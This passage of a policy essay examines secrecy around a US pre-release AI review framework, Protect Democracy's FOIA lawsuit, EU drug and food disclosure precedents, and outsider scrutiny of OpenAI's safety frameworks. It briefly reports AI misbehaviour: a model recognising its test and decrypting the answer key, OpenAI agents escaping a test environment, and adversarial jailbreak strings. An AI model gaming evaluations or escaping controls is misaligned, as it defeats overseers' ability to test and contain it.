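The government then let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It never published their names or explained how it had chosen them. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed, without any public order, to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted.

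Officials may well have had good reasons. Amazon had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that it was concerned about safety at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned.

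The episode makes it harder to call the review voluntary. A developer that declined would know that the government had recently taken a competitor's best models off the market in an hour and a half. The Next Web argues that secret thresholds and a 30-day preview amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly assess or challenge.

### The framework that officials would not "broadcast"

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline, but would not say what was in it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

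The next day the White House met with industry to go through the framework. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among the attendees. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), three people familiar with the discussions said there were no plans to publish the framework. Companies that were not invited did not know what it contained, and nobody would say whether foreign governments could become trusted partners.

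Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September a coalition including the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute wrote to the administration about releasing the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026, lists the signatories). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

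By August, the companies under review could read the rules, but almost nobody else could. A regulator might reasonably hide its test questions from the companies it tests, but this secrecy kept the rules from people who might have checked whether officials and companies were following them.

### Protect Democracy asks for the rules

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the framework. It used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six kinds of record:

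- the text of the framework, the companies taking part or considered for it, and its legal basis
- the terms of participation, the companies and the legal basis for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House had launched in July to coordinate repairs to software weaknesses that companies find with AI

The group later clarified that it did not want the classified tests or thresholds. It hoped such a narrow request would get a quick answer.

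Protect Democracy (2026) said in a sworn statement that the White House science office took ten days to reply that it could not accept requests sent as attachments. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security had not acknowledged the request. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, answered that limited resources would keep it from responding within 20 days.

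The group sued on 1 September. It argued that each new model went through the review under rules nobody could examine in time, so documents released a year later would be of little use. It asked the court to order the agencies to release the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month.

The science office responded faster to the lawsuit than it had to the request, producing 132 pages by 15 September. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had redacted nearly all of them. The pages showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions, but revealed very little else.

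The same day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request further, to four kinds of record. It no longer asked for the names of participating companies and asked instead for the names of the trusted partners. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes what followed as a refusal despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

### Thirty records, sixty pages

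On 30 October the cyber director's office replied for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, saying it could not separate out any harmless part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents.

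| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security information only if officials have properly classified it under an executive order, according to a Justice Department guide. The letter said that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the government's earlier statements and actions. The June order did not classify the framework, an official had called it unclassified in August, and the White House had gone through it with companies in a meeting.

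There are ways to reconcile them. Classification rules let officials classify a document after someone has requested it, provided that a senior official takes part and considers that document individually. The framework might also quote the secret threshold, but officials could then black out the threshold and release the rest of the seven pages. The same rules forbid classifying anything to prevent embarrassment or hide a breach of the law.

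A court would want more than a general warning. In September 2025 a judge in the same district court refused to accept an intelligence office's claims under Exemptions 1 and 3, partly because the office had used "identical boilerplate language" for different documents, according to the Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025). The government could face the same objection if it gives one explanation for all 28 messages about trusted partners.

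Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires the government to withhold. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with officials. The Act could plausibly cover a developer's report of a software weakness, but it is much less clear how it could cover a framework that the government wrote itself.

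**Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential business information that the government has obtained from others. According to the index, officials drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This is probably the government's best argument. If Norvane submitted a list of its forty largest customers and officials approved twelve, publishing the twelve names would show Norvane's rivals which customers to pursue. That risk would not justify hiding the criteria officials used to choose them.

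Exemption 5 covers internal advice, including lawyers' advice and communications with the president. The draft order fits this exemption well because it was unfinished and contained a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about which powers the government could use. The government identified this draft as its record of the legal basis for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so outsiders still have no document that explains either.

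The framework itself fits the privilege for internal advice less well because it was finished and in use. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot treat its "working law", the policy it applies, as internal advice. The privilege for presidential communications is wider and can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013), a judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's closest advisers. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument about the framework because Nvidia and Meta have seen it.

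Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these exemptions by 6 November, and there appears to have been none since. The index lists nothing that looks like GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, although the narrowed request covered them.

Other requesters will probably wait longer than Protect Democracy, which had lawyers ready to sue within a month. After twelve weeks, it had the names of two officials and an index, and the summer's models were no longer new. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days.

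### The government's reasons

The administration has some good arguments for secrecy, though it made few of them in public before the October letter. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. If a foreign intelligence service knew exactly which hacking tests the NSA used, it could learn what the agency considers dangerous and what it fails to measure. The worry that developers will train for a known test also applies to the threshold.

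The names of trusted partners are also sensitive because an organisation with early access to a model like Mythos 5 is a tempting target, and a spy with the full list could choose the partner with the weakest security. Companies may be more willing to submit customer lists if they expect officials to keep them confidential.

These arguments justify withholding the tests, the threshold and probably the names, at least until the model is on general sale. They don't justify withholding who conducts the review, how long it takes or how a developer can object. Export controls are a precedent for this kind of partial disclosure. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that bring a product under control, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

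### Donors, small firms and Congress

Critics worry most about favouritism. Protect Democracy's request cites a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that President Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies, including AI developers and their customers, give to his political causes. The group fears that donations could affect which companies get favourable treatment. It has not shown that any donation changed a decision, and would find this very hard to do without the records. Outsiders also cannot confirm that an honest official treated every company alike.

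The companies that know the rules are unlikely to complain. If reviewers cleared a competitor's model in five days but kept Norvane's model Tarn for thirty, Norvane would probably notice. But it might well say nothing, because it would need the same officials to approve its next model. "Fire alarm" oversight works only if someone who can see a problem is free to report it.

Smaller firms have a different complaint, about who gets early access to new models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that around a hundred organisations had early access by August, but that researchers, small companies and civil society groups had no published way to join them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went to approved organisations two weeks before its general release. If four leading models a year followed that pattern, a large bank with early access would have newer tools than a small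 competitor for eight weeks of the year. A hospital choosing between two security companies also could not find out which had early access.

Congress also had to make decisions without the terms. GOLD EAGLE relied on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, and those protections were due to expire on 30 September. A senior official had admitted that the programme would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Protect Democracy argued that legislators could not sensibly decide whether to renew the protections without seeing how the programme worked. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) records that Josh Becker, a California state senator, also supported the group's request for a quick release. California was considering its own AI standards at the time.

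A confidential briefing could have met Congress's needs without publication, but it would not have helped the small firm or the hospital.

### What the case means for developers' documents

The case contains no evidence that American officials mishandled a developer's file, whether by leaking test results like Norvane's, ignoring a fault in them or using them to help a competitor. Someone can criticise everything the White House did in August and still want developers' training methods kept from the public.

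The US case undermines an assumption behind authority-only access, namely that only the documents will be secret. The rules, the recipients and the authority's findings became secret too. Even China publishes the pass mark for its tests, and the EU publishes the procedure the Commission uses to examine models.

One administration's conduct is limited evidence about governments in general. The American review rests on an executive order and on companies' cooperation, whereas the EU's AI Office works under published legislation that EU courts can enforce. The most likely explanation for the difference is that nobody in the US government had a clear duty to publish. If so, a law that makes an authority the only reader of developers' files should also require it to publish its rules and account for its decisions.

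### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. Her article lists five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. The middle column shows what outsiders know so far.

| Question | What is public | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | It depends on hacking ability. The threshold is classified. | The kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides |
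| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days | A maximum period, after which the developer can release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power |
| Who gets early access? | "Trusted partners", whose names are secret | Published criteria for eligibility |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Nothing | Written reasons, a way to get restrictions lifted and an appeal to a different authority |
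| What will the public learn? | The order does not require officials to publish the framework. | Yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction |

Officials could answer all five without publishing any of a developer's technical documentation, and probably without revealing the classified tests. The yearly figures would take especially little work to produce. If they showed that reviews took between five and thirty days, journalists could ask why, even if the government did not name the companies.

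De Mooy also wants consequences for officials who fail to report. They might have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could make the programme expire unless legislators renewed it. Such consequences would address the main weakness the case exposed, since the White House faced no penalty for staying silent in August.

### Bills in Congress

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would go further than De Mooy's questions because it covers developers as well as the government. De Mooy describes it as requiring transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. It would use the same computing threshold as California's SB 53. Auditors would presumably need to read technical documentation, so this proposal is the most likely to let someone other than an official read Norvane's results by language.

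The AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower and would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Congress, but not the public, would then learn about incidents that the department keeps secret.

Both were still bills when De Mooy wrote about them in August, and neither appears to have become law since. If Congress adopted the Senate draft's power to block unsafe models but did not require the rules for using that power to be published, Norvane could no longer decline the review, and outsiders would know no more about it than they do now.

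## How much harm publication does

Supporters of disclosure to governments alone predict that attackers will use published documents, rivals will copy from them, developers will train for published tests, and engineers will stop recording bad news. The evidence is uneven, and little of it comes from documents that AI companies were legally required to publish. However, two EU agencies have published companies' safety files for years, and their experience helps test these predictions.

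### What developers take out

METR read the full text of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and described the five redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought publishing any of them would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

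According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic removed details from the pilot report about how it filtered training data, how it trained its models, how one generation differed from the next and how far its internal research had got. Concern about misuse is more prominent in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against weapons misuse. Its public version leaves out information that could help attackers, along with company secrets and unfinished analysis. Anthropic withheld a whole appendix of its *Risk Report* (2026).

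These redactions seem to have hidden little that would change a reader's mind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says in the report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

One worrying exception is an incident that Anthropic cut entirely from its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had asked its own model, Mythos 5, to review a draft. According to The Next Web, the model objected that the incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but released the report without the incident.

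Counting redactions also understates what the public misses, because a developer doesn't have to redact information it never included. METR found no marked redactions to assess in Anthropic's section on automated research, yet the section relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. OpenAI describes the training data for GPT-5.5 Instant as coming from the public internet, partners, users and its own trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* judged almost identical wording about two earlier models unclear.

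### Attackers

Nobody has publicly identified an attacker who got past a model's safeguards with the help of a system card or risk report. This is only limited evidence that publication does little harm, because developers already remove the most dangerous details, and an attacker who used the rest would have no reason to admit it. Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers misused its models, but a company that can see what attackers typed usually can't see what they had read beforehand.

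Published attack research is a better guide to what a very detailed document could do. In 2023 Zou and colleagues released code that generated strings of odd characters, which made several open models answer dangerous requests. Many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. The researchers had warned the companies, which could block the specific strings but had no quick defence against the method. The 32 Portuguese requests that got through Tarn's filter would be much more like those strings than like a system card.

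Publicity can also speed up a repair. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosing a weakness made a software company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But disclosure also alerts attackers, and many users install patches late. Norvane could avoid much of that problem if Tarn ran only on its own servers, because one repair would protect every user at once. It could publish the 68% figure the day after the repair. If customers ran their own copies of Tarn, Norvane would have to wait until most of them had updated.

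The evidence therefore supports a short delay for specific weaknesses, but not permanent secrecy.

### How rivals catch up

Most known cases of copying in AI did not involve published documents. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral acknowledged that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models.

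Staff can also take secrets with them. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China. Ding had copied thousands of pages of internal files. The case partly supports secrecy because it shows that detailed technical documents can be worth stealing.

Rivals also learn from papers that explain a method. In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had taught its R1 model to reason by rewarding correct answers. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a small model on a number game, for about $30 of computing. No comparable case involves a system card, probably because system cards contain little about methods.

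Reproducing an effect in a small model isn't enough to catch up. Scher points out that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a rival needs a lot of computing power to find the good ones. Few researchers can push the frontier forward, perhaps tens of thousands. But Norvane's closest competitors would already have the computers and the people, and a document showing which ideas had worked at scale could save them their most expensive experiments.

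This is good evidence for keeping Norvane's training recipe secret, but not for withholding the 68% figure, which would not help a competitor build a better model.

### Published test questions

The evidence of harm is strongest for test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first 60% of each question in a public set of 500 mathematics problems. The model completed the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time. It never did so with questions published after its release. The older questions were probably in its training data.

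Liang and colleagues found a similar problem in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). They gave models the description of a software bug, without the code, and asked which file contained the bug. Models named the right file in up to 76% of cases from a popular public test, but in at most 53% of cases from projects outside it.

Some models can now look up answers during a test. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found leaked answers online to nine of the 1,266 questions in a test of web searching. For two others, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. These eleven questions hardly changed its overall score, but a more capable model might do this more often.

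The usual remedy is to publish the results and keep the questions private. For MMLU-CF, a new version of a well-known general knowledge test, Microsoft researchers released half the questions for practice and kept the other half private. GPT-4o scored about 73% on the private half, compared with 88% on the original test, although the new questions may also be harder.

Private questions also have to stay out of the developer's training data, which is difficult if the developer wrote them. According to The Next Web, the review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report noted that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. Norvane could guard against this by having an outside body write and hold a second set of dangerous requests, including some in Portuguese.

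### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation provides the best precedent for the argument from candour. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

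1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of something unsafe.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the person for more detail. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter.
3. If there is an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can deal with it.
4. NASA adds many of the anonymised reports to a database that anyone can search.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish people, unless they involve accidents or crimes. If it learns of a breach in some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who broke the rule by accident, filed a report within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years.

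NASA has received about two million reports and maintains that it has never exposed a reporter's identity. Many describe errors and near misses that officials would otherwise never have heard about. The number of crashes the system prevented is harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and collision warnings improved over the same period.

NASA's confidential aviation reporting system is good evidence for protecting people who volunteer information, but not for keeping required documents secret. NASA hides the reporter's name but publishes much of what the reporter wrote. Pilots can also choose not to report, whereas a company can be penalized for leaving required information out of a document. And Boeing did not tell the FAA everything about the software on the 737 MAX, even though what it submitted was confidential.

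An AI version would suit an engineer who noticed a mistake like the one Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 contractors had access and generated 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so the usual reviews could not catch the problem. Someone who had spotted it early might have been more willing to tell a neutral body than a manager.

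Anthropic published this failure itself and corrected its February risk report, which had overlooked it. The prospect of publication therefore doesn't stop every company from disclosing failures. But Anthropic has built its reputation partly on such reports, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what Norvane would do.

Sharing documents with outside readers can also prompt a company to search more thoroughly. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents found three. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it found a fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. However, METR read the transcripts confidentially, so this is evidence for showing documents to more people rather than for publishing them.

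### Drug trial reports in the EU

When the European Medicines Agency planned to publish the trial reports that drug companies submit, the industry warned that rivals would use them to get copies of their drugs approved in countries with weak protection for trial data. It also feared that outsiders would misread the results and alarm patients, or identify trial participants.

The main lawsuits concerned reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) released on request, like some of those used in the Tamiflu review. After decisions by the European Ombudsman, including one in 2010, EMA had taken the position that trial data were not commercially confidential, according to Mondaq. AbbVie and InterMune sued in 2013 and won temporary orders blocking release, but the Court of Justice set those aside. AbbVie dropped its case in 2014 after agreeing on redactions.

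PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health then argued that EMA should presume such reports to be confidential. They lost in the General Court in 2018 and on appeal in 2020. The courts held that EMA did not have to presume this, and that a company had to show how releasing particular passages would harm it.

Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, EMA publishes reports without waiting for a request. It checks redactions before publication, although EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, suggested checking them only when somebody asked for a document. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) gives the results for the first year, when EMA published reports from 54 applications.

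| | Total published | Companies proposed redactions | EMA accepted redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 54 | 28 | 19 |
| Documents | 3,279 | 145 | 48 |
| Separate claims of secrecy | | 454 | 109 |
| Pages | 1,308,244 | | 134 |

EMA rejected 76% of the claims, most often because the company had not justified them properly or because the information was already public. The claims it accepted included laboratory methods, manufacturing details and plans for future products. These are the nearest equivalents to Norvane's training recipe and release schedule.

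Counting pages understates the redactions, because trial reports contain thousands of pages of routine data and a valuable secret may take up one line. Supporters of publication like to quote the share of pages redacted, 0.01%, but EMA agreed to redact something in more than a third of the applications. The policy covers only the clinical part of an application, so companies' full manufacturing files would never have been published under it. According to Mondaq, EMA is unlikely to start publishing data on individual patients soon.

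The rate of redaction has stayed low. Quigley (2023), in *Transparency*, reports that EMA published data from 46 procedures for Covid products in 2022 and accepted commercial redactions in three. EMA suspended publication for most other drugs in 2018, as it prepared to leave London after Brexit, and resumed it in 2023. According to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, the agency published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures that year.

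There appears to be no public case of a rival using these reports to win approval for a copy. But drug companies do read each other's files. EMA received 732 separate requests for documents in 2025, most of them from the industry. The website's terms may have limited copying, since they allow downloads only for non-commercial research.

There is some evidence that publication makes companies less candid. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports a Janssen official's advice that the safest way to protect a commercial secret is to leave it out of the report. Regulators limit how much a company can leave out by prescribing what a trial report must contain, so it can omit next year's plans but must include patient deaths. Norvane has much more freedom over what goes into a risk assessment, so publication could make its assessments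 less detailed unless the law specified their contents.

### Food-safety studies

The EU went further with food. In 2017 more than a million people signed a petition to ban the weedkiller glyphosate and stop regulators relying on unpublished industry studies. In March 2019 the General Court ruled in two cases that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) was wrong to withhold glyphosate studies, because EU law gives the public a particularly strong right to information about emissions into the environment. Three months later, legislators adopted Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021.

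EFSA now publishes the supporting studies soon after it accepts an application as valid, before it has judged whether the product is safe. Companies objected that rivals would learn about new ingredients long before the products went on sale, and that this could drive innovation out of Europe.

The regulation addresses part of this objection by letting a company ask to keep certain information secret. For most products, this is limited to the manufacturing process, commercial links, business strategy and exact composition. The company must show that disclosure could harm it significantly, and EFSA can still publish information that its safety conclusions depend on. Publication lets rivals read the studies but does not give them permission to reuse the work.

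The regulation also makes it much harder to hide a bad result. When a company commissions a study to support an application, both the company and the laboratory must notify EFSA. If the company later leaves out a notified study without good reason, its application is not valid. Under a similar rule, Norvane could not run the Portuguese test and then drop it from the file because it disliked the result. A competitor that never planned such a test would have nothing to notify, so an AI law would also need to specify which languages developers must test.

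Companies have kept applying for approval. The French firm Gourmey applied for cultivated foie gras in 2024, and the Dutch firm Mosa Meat applied for cultivated beef fat in 2025. Much of these firms' value lies in how they grow the cells, which is the kind of information the regulation lets them protect. But the food case is weaker evidence than the drug case, because there does not seem to be a public count of the pages EFSA has blacked out, and the products that companies decided to launch elsewhere are hard to count.

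### Why AI may be different

Publishing training records would probably do more commercial harm in AI than publishing trial reports did in medicine. A drug company has patents, and for some years regulators will not let a rival rely on its trial data. A rival that copied the drug anyway would need approval to sell it. An AI developer often has only secrecy to protect its methods, and a competitor that learns them can use them without anyone's permission.

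Under the 2023 timetable, EMA aims to publish within 120 days of the scientific opinion on a drug. After a delay that long, Norvane might have replaced Tarn, which would make the results less useful to hospitals but also much less useful to attackers. The checks also take work. In the first year, 14 of the 54 applications failed EMA's initial check and 19 needed corrections to the final package, even though EMA had offered most companies individual help.

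The biggest difference is the worst case. Reading a trial report can't poison a patient, but reading Tarn's successful attacks might help someone make a weapon. A good record can't rule out such a rare event. If an agency published 300 files and nothing went wrong, the chance of harm from each file could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300, a standard statistical rule for 95% confidence). That risk would be tolerable for a lost sale but not for an epidemic. Norvane should keep the 32 requests secret even if drug companies never lose anything from publication.

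## What outsiders do with the documents and lose without them

Publication is worth some risk only if people outside the company and the government make good use of what they read. Developers already publish enough for researchers to grade them and for campaign groups to accuse them of breaking their promises. Gaps in the published documents limit what outsiders can find.

### How much developers publish

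The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 questions, such as whether they reveal how much computing power they used to train a model. Thirty-four questions concern the data, labour and computing power that went into a model, 30 concern the model itself and 36 concern its use after release. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

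| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave IBM 95 out of 100 and gave xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The top three companies sell mainly to businesses, and those customers can probably insist on answers that ordinary users can't get.

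Only part of the fall from 58 to 41 reflects companies disclosing less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team set stricter standards for several questions in 2025 and scored some secretive companies for the first time. Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

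The rise in 2024 came when the researchers first asked companies to submit reports, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions. Some of it had apparently gone unpublished only because nobody had asked for it.

Most companies in the 2025 index published some risk test results, but few gave enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

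In a separate study in December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI graded the promises companies made in twelve safety frameworks, using 65 criteria it adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. These standards are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better without inventing anything.

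All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without a clear justification, which it could notice only because both versions were public. The grades cover only what companies wrote, so a company with a vague framework might still be careful in practice.

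### What vendors leave out

Public agencies that buy AI products need documents too. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, asks vendors to complete a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 fact sheets got full marks on this. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark, often for answers that could describe almost any product. One vendor wrote that it had used "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet".

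Performance results were just as scarce. The researchers found none in 21 of the fact sheets, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Some other vendors gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", without describing the test. Norvane also doesn't describe the test behind its claim that Tarn's filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests.

The interviews help explain why. Vendors worried that rivals would get the fact sheets through public records requests, and one described its methods as "our edge". Others wanted to use the fact sheets to advertise, since the coalition keeps completed ones in a searchable registry. Some didn't know the answer because they had built their products on another company's model. If Norvane never told the maker of the hiring tool what data it used to train Tarn, the maker couldn't tell a city that wanted to buy the tool.

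This is some evidence that publicity makes companies less candid. One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship". But the scores combine public and restricted fact sheets, so they don't show whether confidentiality produces fuller answers. The coalition also mainly checked whether vendors had completed the form, not whether their answers were accurate. And most of the vendors interviewed had 50 employees or fewer, so OpenAI or Google may behave differently.

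### What outsiders have found

Comparing documents, even thin ones, can expose a problem. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company was treating the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published framework required extra safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before release.

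OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

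The Midas Project could not have made this finding if only authorities had access to the documents, because it had to compare the framework with the system card. The Attorney General could have made the same comparison, but the office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September. OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with SB 53. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The group found no tiers in the system cards for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra.

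OpenAI had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, and OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment that summer. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that the new framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements.

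Confidentiality would have prevented this finding too, since nobody outside could have noticed that the tiers were missing. However, an official with the full file could check whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers without publishing them, which the Midas Project cannot do.

No court or official appears to have ruled on either accusation by early December 2026. California sued OpenAI in November, and the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. But the title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the lawsuit does not show that the Midas Project was right.

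The older framework is still useful to critics. After the July hacking incident, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had put its promised safeguards against misalignment in place, according to Fortune (2026). The following month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. Anyone with the old version can check whether OpenAI clarifies the disputed requirement or drops it.

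Outsiders can also notice when a company has tested something other than its product. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Researchers noticed in the small print that Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" that the public could not download. LMArena then tested the public version, which came 32nd. Limiting technical documentation to governments would probably not have prevented this finding, because Meta disclosed the detail in an advertisement rather than in a technical file. But a company that had to publish test records for each version would find it harder to present one version's results as another's.

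Outsiders sometimes find that a document doesn't exist. Australia requires most national government bodies to publish a statement on how they use AI. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 173 such bodies in November 2025 and found statements from 101. They found none from the other 72, though they may have missed statements with unusual titles. If the bodies had instead sent their statements to a central office in confidence, outsiders could not have known which bodies had written one.

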